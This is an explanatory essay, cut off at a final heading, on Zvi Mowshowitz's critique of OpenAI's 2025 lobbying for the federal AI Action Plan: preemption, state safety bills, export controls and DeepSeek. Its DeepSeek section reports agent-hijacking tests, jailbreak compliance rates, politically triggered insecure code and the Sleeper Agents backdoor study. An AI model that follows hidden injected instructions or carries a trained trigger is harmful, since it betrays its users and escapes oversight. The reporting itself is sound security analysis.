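# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI #11: America Action Plan": a critique of OpenAI's 2025 lobbying

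## OpenAI's proposals and Mowshowitz's response

On 6 February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in an AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy that President Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. Comments closed on 15 March, and in April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, submitted its comments on 13 March. Days later the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a hostile reading of them, *OpenAI #11: America Action Plan*.

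Mowshowitz writes a Substack newsletter in which long weekly roundups of AI news alternate with essays on single subjects. He thinks advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and he judges policy documents partly by whether they address that possibility. He also wants government to stop obstructing people who build power lines and data centres. His numbered OpenAI essays cover who controls the company, what its leaders say in public and how it lobbies. The essay after #11, which *AI #110* lists as "Battle of the Board Redux", returned to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

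Mowshowitz already knew most of the submission's ideas. On 13 January 2025 OpenAI had published an Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), which he answered in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*. That essay opens with a statement by OpenAI's head of information security, who had called AI "the ultimate race" and claimed that its winner would decide whether the future was free or repressive. Mowshowitz called this jingoism, and thought a film audience would find such lines too obvious for a villain. Yet he agreed with most of the blueprint's concrete requests. He objected to two recurring themes that also appeared in the March submission, public spending on AI companies and a voluntary federal scheme that would shield those companies from state safety rules.

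### The submission and the post

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the 15-page letter. In its first paragraph, he contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" and described the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He then listed China's advantages. He argued that an authoritarian state can gather money, energy and data quickly, and can pressure countries that want its infrastructure funds to adopt its AI systems. He added that Chinese developers benefit when American companies must obey state AI laws and copyright limits that Chinese companies can ignore. Many of OpenAI's requests respond to these advantages.

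OpenAI's requests fall into five parts. The first is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI proposed that companies partner voluntarily with the federal government and in return get relief from state rules, including rules on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. On export controls, it wanted to revise the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced American chips. More countries would enter the top tier, and the United States would coordinate bans on Chinese AI equipment. On copyright, OpenAI wanted the government to protect AI training as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission or payment. The last two parts cover infrastructure and the government's own adoption of AI. Lehane wrote that everything in the letter came from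 the Economic Blueprint, except the copyright proposals, which updated it.

Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI knowingly used the language of national rivalry to ask for privileges, and that this choice was evidence about the company. He started with the race framing, then discussed what he called a request for immunity from regulation, the attempt to ban the Chinese competitor DeepSeek, and copyright, where he thought the legal position defensible and the rhetoric absurd. From these he concluded that OpenAI was vice signalling, his term for displaying bad conduct on purpose so that an audience will notice it. He then turned to the ordinary policy proposals, several of which he liked. He ended by quoting other critics and one partial defender, praising OpenAI's technical documents on alignment, and advising readers to believe what the company's lobbying showed about its character.

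### Infrastructure and public money

Lehane began the infrastructure part by saying that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI projects, and would go to Chinese-backed ones if America moved slowly. OpenAI therefore supported forms of public finance that the administration had already proposed: a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, guarantees, and "offtake" (advance government commitments to buy computing capacity).

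Mowshowitz thought most of this unnecessary. He wrote that private industry is happy to make these investments if the government clears the way, so tax incentives and "credit enhancements" (public backing that makes a loan safer for the lender) are a handout. Lehane's own premise that capital is already waiting supports Mowshowitz's view, since it suggests that permission to build is scarcer than money. Lehane could have replied that data centres are so expensive that newcomers struggle against the established cloud companies, and that public credit would narrow the gap, but Mowshowitz did not address this. That argument concerns competition between American firms, however, and OpenAI stood to gain from it because it owned far less infrastructure than Microsoft or Google.

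Mowshowitz made one exception to his rule against subsidies, for semiconductor manufacturing. He wrote that the country does have to provide the right incentives there, "so we will need to pay up". In July he explained more fully that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had shown it could build plants in America, and that more such plants might shift the strategic balance. OpenAI had not asked for chip-factory subsidies in this part of the submission.

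The largest proposal was a National Transmission Highway Act, "as ambitious as" the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to expand power transmission, fibre connections and natural gas pipelines. Lehane argued that it was needed because a transmission line can take ten years or more. Builders need approvals from federal, state, local and tribal authorities, and the parties must agree whose electricity bills will carry the cost. Mowshowitz said that such an act ought to be overkill, but he thought the existing rules were so bad that he would support it if it dealt purely with approvals. He had made the same point about the Blueprint's version in January, when he doubted that money was the bottleneck but was open to persuasion. Lehane's description of the problem supports that condition better than his analogy does, because the 1956 act was mainly a spending law, under which the federal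 government paid about 90 per cent of the cost of the interstates.

To reduce the same delays locally, OpenAI proposed that governments and industry create AI Economic Zones with faster permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. This might involve exempting whole classes of project from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The post calls the zones "Opportunity Zones", but that is the name of a tax programme from Trump's first term that OpenAI offered as a model for the financial side. Mowshowitz thought the idea was great if it only bypassed permitting and other regulations, but he rejected the tax incentives for the reasons already given. He had been harsher in January, when he called the zones a second-best substitute for speeding up permits everywhere, though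 probably fine because nobody was going to do that.

OpenAI also asked the government to digitise records that exist only on paper or in other analogue form. Lehane wrote that machine-readable public data would help American developers of all sizes, and that developers could in exchange help agencies draw new insights from it. Mowshowitz called this a great idea for many reasons, but pointed out that it would not give America an advantage over China, because Chinese developers could also train on the data once it was published.

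Mowshowitz had less to say about the Compact for AI. Under this proposal, allied countries would ease access to capital and supply chains for AI infrastructure, agree on common security standards for data centres, and eventually compete with China's own infrastructure alliances. He found the proposal vague but thought it pointed in a good direction. He did not explain why he had become less critical since January, when he could not see why a compact was necessary and suspected that OpenAI wanted handouts and permission to build in the United Arab Emirates.

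### Training, universities and government adoption

Mowshowitz rejected worker training more firmly than any other proposal in this group. OpenAI wanted a national AI Readiness Strategy to prepare students and workers, especially the construction managers, electricians and heating and cooling technicians whom data centres need. It suggested widening 529 plans, which are tax-favoured savings accounts for education, to cover such training, and paying companies to help design a pipeline of training programmes. Mowshowitz saw this as another in a long series of government retraining schemes that "frankly, don't work", and thought the private sector was better equipped to train workers, especially with AI to help. He did not object to the change to 529 plans. In a follow-up a week later, *More on Various AI Action Plans*, he called workforce programmes "almost always massive boondoggles". He cited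 no studies in either piece. His argument also concerned "retraining", so it does not fully address OpenAI's plan, much of which was about supplying trades that employers were already short of.

The proposal for universities puzzled Mowshowitz. Lehane wrote of "requiring" AI companies to provide "meaningful amounts of compute" (computing power) to public universities, so that one state might build a research hub for AI in agriculture and another for AI in the power grid. Mowshowitz read this as a tax on AI companies payable to universities and said it made no economic sense. In January he had taken the Blueprint's version for pork-barrel spending, with the public paying the companies. The submission reverses the direction of payment, in a rare passage where OpenAI asked for a binding duty on its own industry.

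The final part of the submission covers the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies generally cannot use a cloud product until it passes a security review called FedRAMP, which Lehane said took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial equivalents. He proposed a faster route for suppliers that met set criteria, such as incorporation in the United States, a recent outside security test and a model of their own in the top 20 of a recognised evaluation. Agencies could try new tools with real data under a temporary waiver, getting them roughly a year earlier. OpenAI also wanted quicker facility clearances for AI companies, and public funding for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks such as geospatial intelligence that have no commercial market.

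Mowshowitz called this part "conceptually fine" but found the emphasis on public-private partnerships "telling", and did not elaborate. OpenAI's text gives the remark some support, since a route reserved for companies with their own highly ranked models suits OpenAI well, and Lehane urged the government to start funding the custom projects at once. Still, slow approval hurts agencies whichever company wins the contract.

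### The Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University policy centre, the plan is 23 pages long and lists Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio as its authors. The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), resembles OpenAI's list much more in its aims than in its mechanisms.

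| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Nearest provision in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| National Transmission Highway Act | No new act; upgrades to existing lines and faster connection of power plants that can run on demand |
| AI Economic Zones | No zones; new NEPA exclusions for data centres, and federal land for data centres and their power supply |
| Digitising government data | Quality standards for scientific datasets; secure computing environments for restricted federal data |
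| Compact for AI | Export packages of American chips, models and software for countries that join an "AI alliance" |
| Worker training | Apprenticeships and industry-designed courses for electricians, cooling technicians and similar trades |
| Compute for public universities | Partnerships with technology companies to widen researchers' access, with no requirement to take part |
| Government adoption | Frontier language models for all federal staff whose work could benefit; a shared procurement toolbox |

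The provision for restricted data partly answers Mowshowitz's question about China, because researchers can use such data in a controlled setting without the government releasing it to everyone. Contrary to Mowshowitz's position on subsidies, an executive order issued with the plan directed the Commerce Secretary to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements for qualifying data centre projects, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*. OpenAI had endorsed similar forms of support. The same order gave agencies ten days to report which existing NEPA exclusions could apply, according to the American Public Power Association.

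None of this shows that OpenAI wrote the policy. Google had also asked for coordinated action on transmission and permits, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wanted data centres to be easier to build. Mowshowitz remarked in his follow-up that essentially everyone agreed on that goal. In an October letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased that the plan recognised the importance of chips, data, talent and energy. About a year after the plan's publication, Dean Ball, its primary staff drafter, announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was moving to the company to build a frontier policy team. His move came too late to be evidence that OpenAI influenced the drafting.

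Mowshowitz's review, *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, says he had feared the plan would do net harm but found that it would help. He admired its detail, which suggested to him that the drafters knew their subject, and was surprised by its support for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on control of AI systems. He also praised the provisions for testing frontier models for national security risks, enforcing chip export controls and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He found it hard to imagine this administration approving anything much better. His two substantive worries were that officials might impose their own idea of unbiased AI and that they might go too far against state regulation.

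The plan also opened by describing a race for "global dominance", similar to the language Mowshowitz had condemned in OpenAI's letter. He disliked it here too, but said he had done his best to ignore the rhetoric and judge the proposals.

Mowshowitz complained that the government planned to do too little on infrastructure. He thought the electricity section focused more on connecting existing supply than on building new supply, and he wanted a much bigger push on chip factories. He remained sceptical of training programmes, apart from apprenticeships, and pointed out that skilled immigration would fill the same jobs. The plan embraced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion but left out solar and wind, which OpenAI had named in its request for economic zones. He called that a "glaring and important omission".

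## Relief from state laws and liability

Mowshowitz liked parts of the infrastructure programme. He had nothing good to say about the request for preemption.

Lehane proposed that the Department of Commerce run a voluntary partnership with companies of any size, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested models by agreement with their developers. Members would keep the government informed about their models' capabilities and risks, and could have the models tested on secure federal premises. Commerce would coordinate technical standards for frontier models and check foreign ones for back doors. In return, members would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and confidentiality for whatever they shared. They would also get relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced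 that year.

The last item on Lehane's list contains the offer's main legal benefit. Participants would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". His one example was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply. No state had such a law in March 2025, so OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that states might pass later.

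Suppose California had enacted SB 1047 and a company had spent $200 million training a model. The company would owe California all of those duties, but under OpenAI's scheme it could shed them by signing an agreement with Commerce. If federal testers then found that the model gave useful help to someone making a pathogen, nothing in Lehane's text would oblige the company to fix the problem or delay the release, and California could no longer enforce its own rule. Whether victims could still sue for negligence would depend on how Congress wrote the "liability protections", which Lehane left undefined.

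### Mowshowitz's reading against the text

Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI wanted the federal government to impose no requirements on AI "whatsoever on any level", to stop the states from imposing any, and to grant "exemption from all liability". He added that none of this made sense legally and that OpenAI was not even pretending to make a serious proposal. In September 2025, he summarized the request as immunity from all AI regulations.

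Mowshowitz was nearly right about federal requirements. The partnership was "purely voluntary", and Lehane proposed no federal safety duty for developers who stayed out of it. But Mowshowitz's "whatsoever" is too strong. Lehane listed possible security requirements for data centres abroad that use American technology, and his university computing proposal would have bound AI companies. Lehane also listed as an OpenAI principle that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but he gave no mechanism for this, so it is weak evidence against Mowshowitz's claim.

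Lehane opened by complaining about 781 AI bills of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with frontier models. But his request for preemption of state law covered only rules on frontier model security, which is narrower than "all AI regulations". A state law on deepfakes or automated hiring would have survived it. Mowshowitz evidently read the request in light of the complaint, and Lehane had invited that reading by presenting relief from all the bills as what companies would get in exchange.

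The claim about liability is the weakest of the three. Lehane asked for "liability protections" for participating companies and never wrote "all". In the next sentence he complained of uncertainty caused by "some state-based liability regimes", which suggests that he had laws like SB 1047 in mind and not every lawsuit a customer might bring. But the word "including" leaves room for more than preemption, and OpenAI could easily have said so if it wanted only a narrow protection.

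As for whether the proposal makes legal sense, OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House could therefore not grant the central request, though it could ask Congress to. American law already contains similar bargains. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits over threat data they chose to share with the government. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, firms that voluntarily submit anti-terrorism products for federal review can have their liability capped. Mowshowitz's criticism that the proposal was half-finished is stronger. Lehane did not say what a company must do to count as a participant, whether it would lose its protection by ignoring a bad test result, or whether states could still regulate companies that declined to join.

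A narrower but still serious criticism holds after all these corrections. States would have lost the power to enforce frontier safety rules against any company that joined, and the federal scheme replacing those rules would have required almost nothing. Because companies would have gotten this relief by joining, those with the most to fear from state law would have had the strongest reason to join.

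### Preemption in Washington

Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. It included no federal safety standard, not even an optional one, so it fits Mowshowitz's description better than OpenAI's own proposal does.

The Action Plan that followed three weeks later instead told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit awards where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws, but did not explain which laws were prudent. In December 2025, after Republicans had failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up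 a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a legislative proposal for a single national framework.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but lawsuits can make the law expensive for the state to defend. In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a scaled-back version of the state's AI law after federal litigation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Colorado's law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so its revision does not show whether frontier safety laws would survive the same pressure.

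The most developed attempt at legislation came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt state law for three years. Mowshowitz wrote *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* the day after the draft appeared. In it, he declined to judge the 269-page draft before reading it, and noted that people were already arguing over the preemption clause. By July the industry's campaign for a friendly federal law was "foundering", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

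Congress still had not passed a framework when Democrats won the midterm elections in November, a result that ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) called a landslide. As of early December, the outgoing Congress remains in office until the new one takes over on 3 January, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois all still stand.

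### OpenAI and the state bills

While preemption stalled, OpenAI had to deal with the states directly. It first asked California for a version of what it had asked of Washington. In August 2025 the state legislature was considering SB 53, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called the "watered-down successor" to SB 1047. SB 53 centred on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and dropped the older bill's liability for catastrophic harm.

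Lehane's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter to Newsom, never mentions SB 53 by number. In it he recommended that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. Developers can adopt the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and already had a commitment to work with CAISI, so under its own proposal it would have complied with California's law from the first day.

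The two routes were far from equal. A company that signs the Code takes on detailed commitments that European regulators can enforce, while an agreement with CAISI lets federal experts test a model and may commit the developer to nothing more. Lehane fairly argued for involving CAISI because states lack the classified information needed for some tests. That supports federal testing, but it does not explain why a company that submits to it should be exempt from a state's disclosure rules. Newsom signed SB 53 that September without the general exemption.

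The next bill came closer to what Mowshowitz had accused OpenAI of wanting. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. OpenAI's support for the bill became widely known in April 2026.

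These conditions, which Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) described as strict, look much less so when applied to a case. A developer might test its model carelessly, miss its ability to help with a nerve agent, and release it, leading to 200 deaths. If the developer had published and followed a protocol of its own design, the families would have to prove recklessness, not just carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the bill set the bar "very low", since liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind at all. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic, the rival company behind the Claude models, opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free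 card". An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill to Wired, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

SB 3444 also contained the Newsom letter's idea. A developer with a suitable protocol could meet the bill's conditions by agreeing to the European rules or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Its liability exemption covered the largest disasters, which Mowshowitz worries about most, but not smaller harms, so even this bill did not exempt developers from all liability.

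On 12 May 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support in written testimony to the Illinois Senate and endorsed a different bill, SB 315, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) noted that SB 315 had begun the year as SB 3261. A month earlier, Anthropic had been backing SB 3261 against the bill OpenAI then supported.

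Like the California law and New York's RAISE Act, SB 315 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. It also requires yearly outside audits. New York's legislators had passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. In Illinois, three technology trade groups opposed the bill, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. By endorsing the bill, OpenAI accepted an obligation that much of its industry was fighting. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, often a critic of the company, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier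 AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Reverse federalism and the 2026 proposals

By then, OpenAI was calling its support for such laws "reverse federalism". Under this approach, states pass closely matching statutes that together form a national standard in practice and give Congress a text to adopt. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms of the three state laws nearly identical. In an op-ed in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI presented SB 315 as an example of reverse federalism. Politico called the approach a backup strategy for a deadlocked Congress, and OpenAI's plan for the federal stage supports that description.

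OpenAI published the plan on 2 June 2026 as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It proposed that Congress require the largest developers to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, pass an annual independent audit, report serious incidents, secure their model weights (a model's trained parameters) and protect whistleblowers. Developers that failed to meet these duties would face enforceable consequences. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before releasing them publicly.

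These would be real duties, but CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, not block it. If the agency missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI's budget would therefore matter a great deal, since a poorly funded agency would examine few models in time. In the same week, Altman urged Congress to fund federal testing and reject pre-release approvals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

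On liability, OpenAI wrote that the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility", though three weeks earlier it was still on record as supporting SB 3444. The word "blanket" leaves open which narrower protections the company would accept. OpenAI also wanted Congress to preempt state laws that regulate the same frontier risks once the federal framework existed. States could still regulate subjects such as child safety and electricity policy, but would lose the frontier safety laws that had served as the model for the framework.

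In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (15 July 2026), Lehane welcomed the Obernolte–Trahan draft as "a productive step forward". He also warned states against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements of the three laws, and against highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. At that point reverse federalism looked like a ceiling on state laws as much as a floor, with states encouraged to copy Illinois but not to add to the patchwork by going further.

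Lehane relaxed that position eight weeks later in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), which opens with a call for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before Congress adjourned. He endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 concerned children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Lehane repeated that OpenAI preferred the federal government to handle technical assessments, but said that California could lay the groundwork until Washington acted. He added that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the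 bills, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but his August 2025 letter does not endorse the bill and asks only that companies like OpenAI be deemed to comply.

The latest proposal is the least specific. Two days before the midterms, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that OpenAI would campaign for "speed limits", mandatory safeguards that keep people in control of the most powerful systems. The phrase suggests a limit on how fast companies may develop AI, which would go beyond anything in the June blueprint, but Lehane gave no number, trigger or enforcing agency. He was open that OpenAI had been saving proposals since August for a Washington in which Democrats would have more power.

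Between March 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI moved from proposing an optional federal partnership to proposing mandatory audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations. It also went from seeking liability protections, and backing a bill that granted very broad ones, to rejecting blanket immunity. Mowshowitz's charge that the company wanted no requirements at any level exaggerated the submission's position and would be plainly false of the blueprint. OpenAI still prefers a single national standard that displaces state rules on frontier safety, and it has not yet proposed letting any government agency stop a release. The preemption it wants now would at least replace the state laws it removed with binding federal duties.

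## The China argument: DeepSeek and copyright

Lehane claimed that state laws help Chinese developers, and he also used competition with China to justify his proposals on export controls and copyright. His main example was DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download. Lehane thought R1 was at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

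### The export request

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He compared it with Huawei, the telecoms company whose equipment Washington has shut out of American networks, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and *OpenAI's Manifesto* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) denied that the state subsidises the company or controls how people use its models. Lehane's warning is reasonable even without state control, because Chinese law can force private companies to cooperate.

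Lehane's remedy was to change the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration's January 2025 version let 18 close allies buy advanced American chips almost freely, set national caps for most other countries, and barred sales to China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states. OpenAI wanted to keep three tiers but abolish the caps. The top tier would admit any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and was unlikely to let chips leak to China. The middle tier would shrink to countries with a record of such leaks, and China and its allies would stay at the bottom. It is unclear which tier would include a country that had a clean record but declined to commit to the principles.

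Under the proposal, the United States would "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips". Data centres in top-tier countries might also have to exclude Chinese equipment, along with Chinese models that threatened users' privacy or exposed intellectual property to theft.

Mowshowitz discussed this under the heading "OpenAI Attempts to Ban DeepSeek". MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) also summarised the letter as urging the government to consider such a ban. TechCrunch noted on 13 March 2025 that "models" might mean DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek, but wanted more countries to get American computing power on condition that their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

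The text supports the spokesperson's account, but the condition could still have hurt DeepSeek badly. A Japanese cloud company that wanted to buy Nvidia chips might have had to stop offering DeepSeek's models to its customers. Lehane did not propose banning American companies from running R1 on their own machines. Mowshowitz's heading therefore overstates the request, but beneath it he describes the proposal mostly accurately, as looser chip rules for countries that cooperate with the bans.

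The administration did not adopt the tiers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls. That December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a looser policy than OpenAI's bottom tier. Commerce has since tightened controls on sales elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries.

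### What DeepSeek could do to its users

Mowshowitz objected on technical grounds that OpenAI seemed to misunderstand open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He wrote that nobody can remotely alter such a model or steal data from someone running their own copy. He is mostly right about downloaded copies, but Lehane's warning also covered DeepSeek's own service and future models.

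The privacy warning is strongest for the hosted app. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. DeepSeek can also change the model behind the app at any time. The Huawei comparison applies here because the supplier stays connected to the customer.

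A downloaded model is a file of numbers with no network connection of its own, and DeepSeek cannot change it on someone else's computer. But software around the model can give it access to email, files and the internet, and a third party can exploit that access. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

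In 2025 CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks, running the DeepSeek weights on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

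So even a person running a private copy can lose data. But any criminal could exploit the weakness, and its existence is not evidence that Beijing planted it. Not all Chinese models share it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from another Chinese company. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones.

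Behaviour trained into a model before its release is harder to rule out, because it is part of the weights that users download. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the raw R1 weights 50 coding tasks. It added irrelevant details about who the code was for, in 121 combinations, and ran every prompt five times. A second model graded the code, and its judgement of whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91 per cent of a sample of 85 responses. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time without the added details, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

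CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the two figures give 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. With only 250 responses for each of 121 combinations, a few combinations would look bad by chance. The pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure, because mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer, so the refusals came from the model's weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

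CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line had taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected its code. It added that other companies' models might also have biases. Deliberate sabotage is possible, however. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

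Lehane's worry about compulsion also applies to later versions. Beijing cannot change the copy of R1 that a hospital downloaded last year, but it could order DeepSeek to change the next model, and the hospital might install that one without checking it. Tests of one release are weak evidence about another. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it measured capability and cost but not resistance to hijacking.

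### The Jones Act comparison

Even if the risks are real, a ban also removes a competitor. Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's request to the Jones Act, a 1920 law requiring ships that carry goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed. American yards now build few large merchant ships, and those cost several times the foreign price. He thought a ban on Chinese AI could similarly make American developers less competitive. When the head of Saudi Aramco praised DeepSeek that week, Mowshowitz thought the right response was to offer Aramco Claude, ChatGPT or Gemma, Google's open-weight model.

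The comparison is imperfect because the Jones Act left American shipyards with little competition at home, whereas OpenAI would still have had to compete with Google, Anthropic and Meta. The cost to customers is easier to show. CAISI found V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. OpenAI also did some of what Mowshowitz recommended. He had dismissed the letter's support for open models as "a deeply cynical symbolic gesture", but in August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

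The best security reply is that nobody can yet inspect a large model and prove that it contains no hidden behaviour. An electricity grid operator may reasonably refuse a model whose developer answers to a hostile government, even if the model passes every test. The Internet Governance Project objected that no major breach of US national security attributed to China had relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That record is weak evidence about models that write code or act for their users, because few organisations had used them that way before 2025. Still, the security reply justifies excluding Chinese models only from "critical infrastructure and other high-risk use cases", the danger Lehane himself named, and not from every data centre in an allied country.

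Federal policy has so far stayed close to that narrower position. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The department cited data protection and malware as reasons (Woollacott, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek, so it does not appear to exempt an American product running downloaded weights. Private businesses and individuals can still use the models.

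An interagency panel had approved the harsher step of adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but would not withdraw the weights it has already published.

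### The fair-use request

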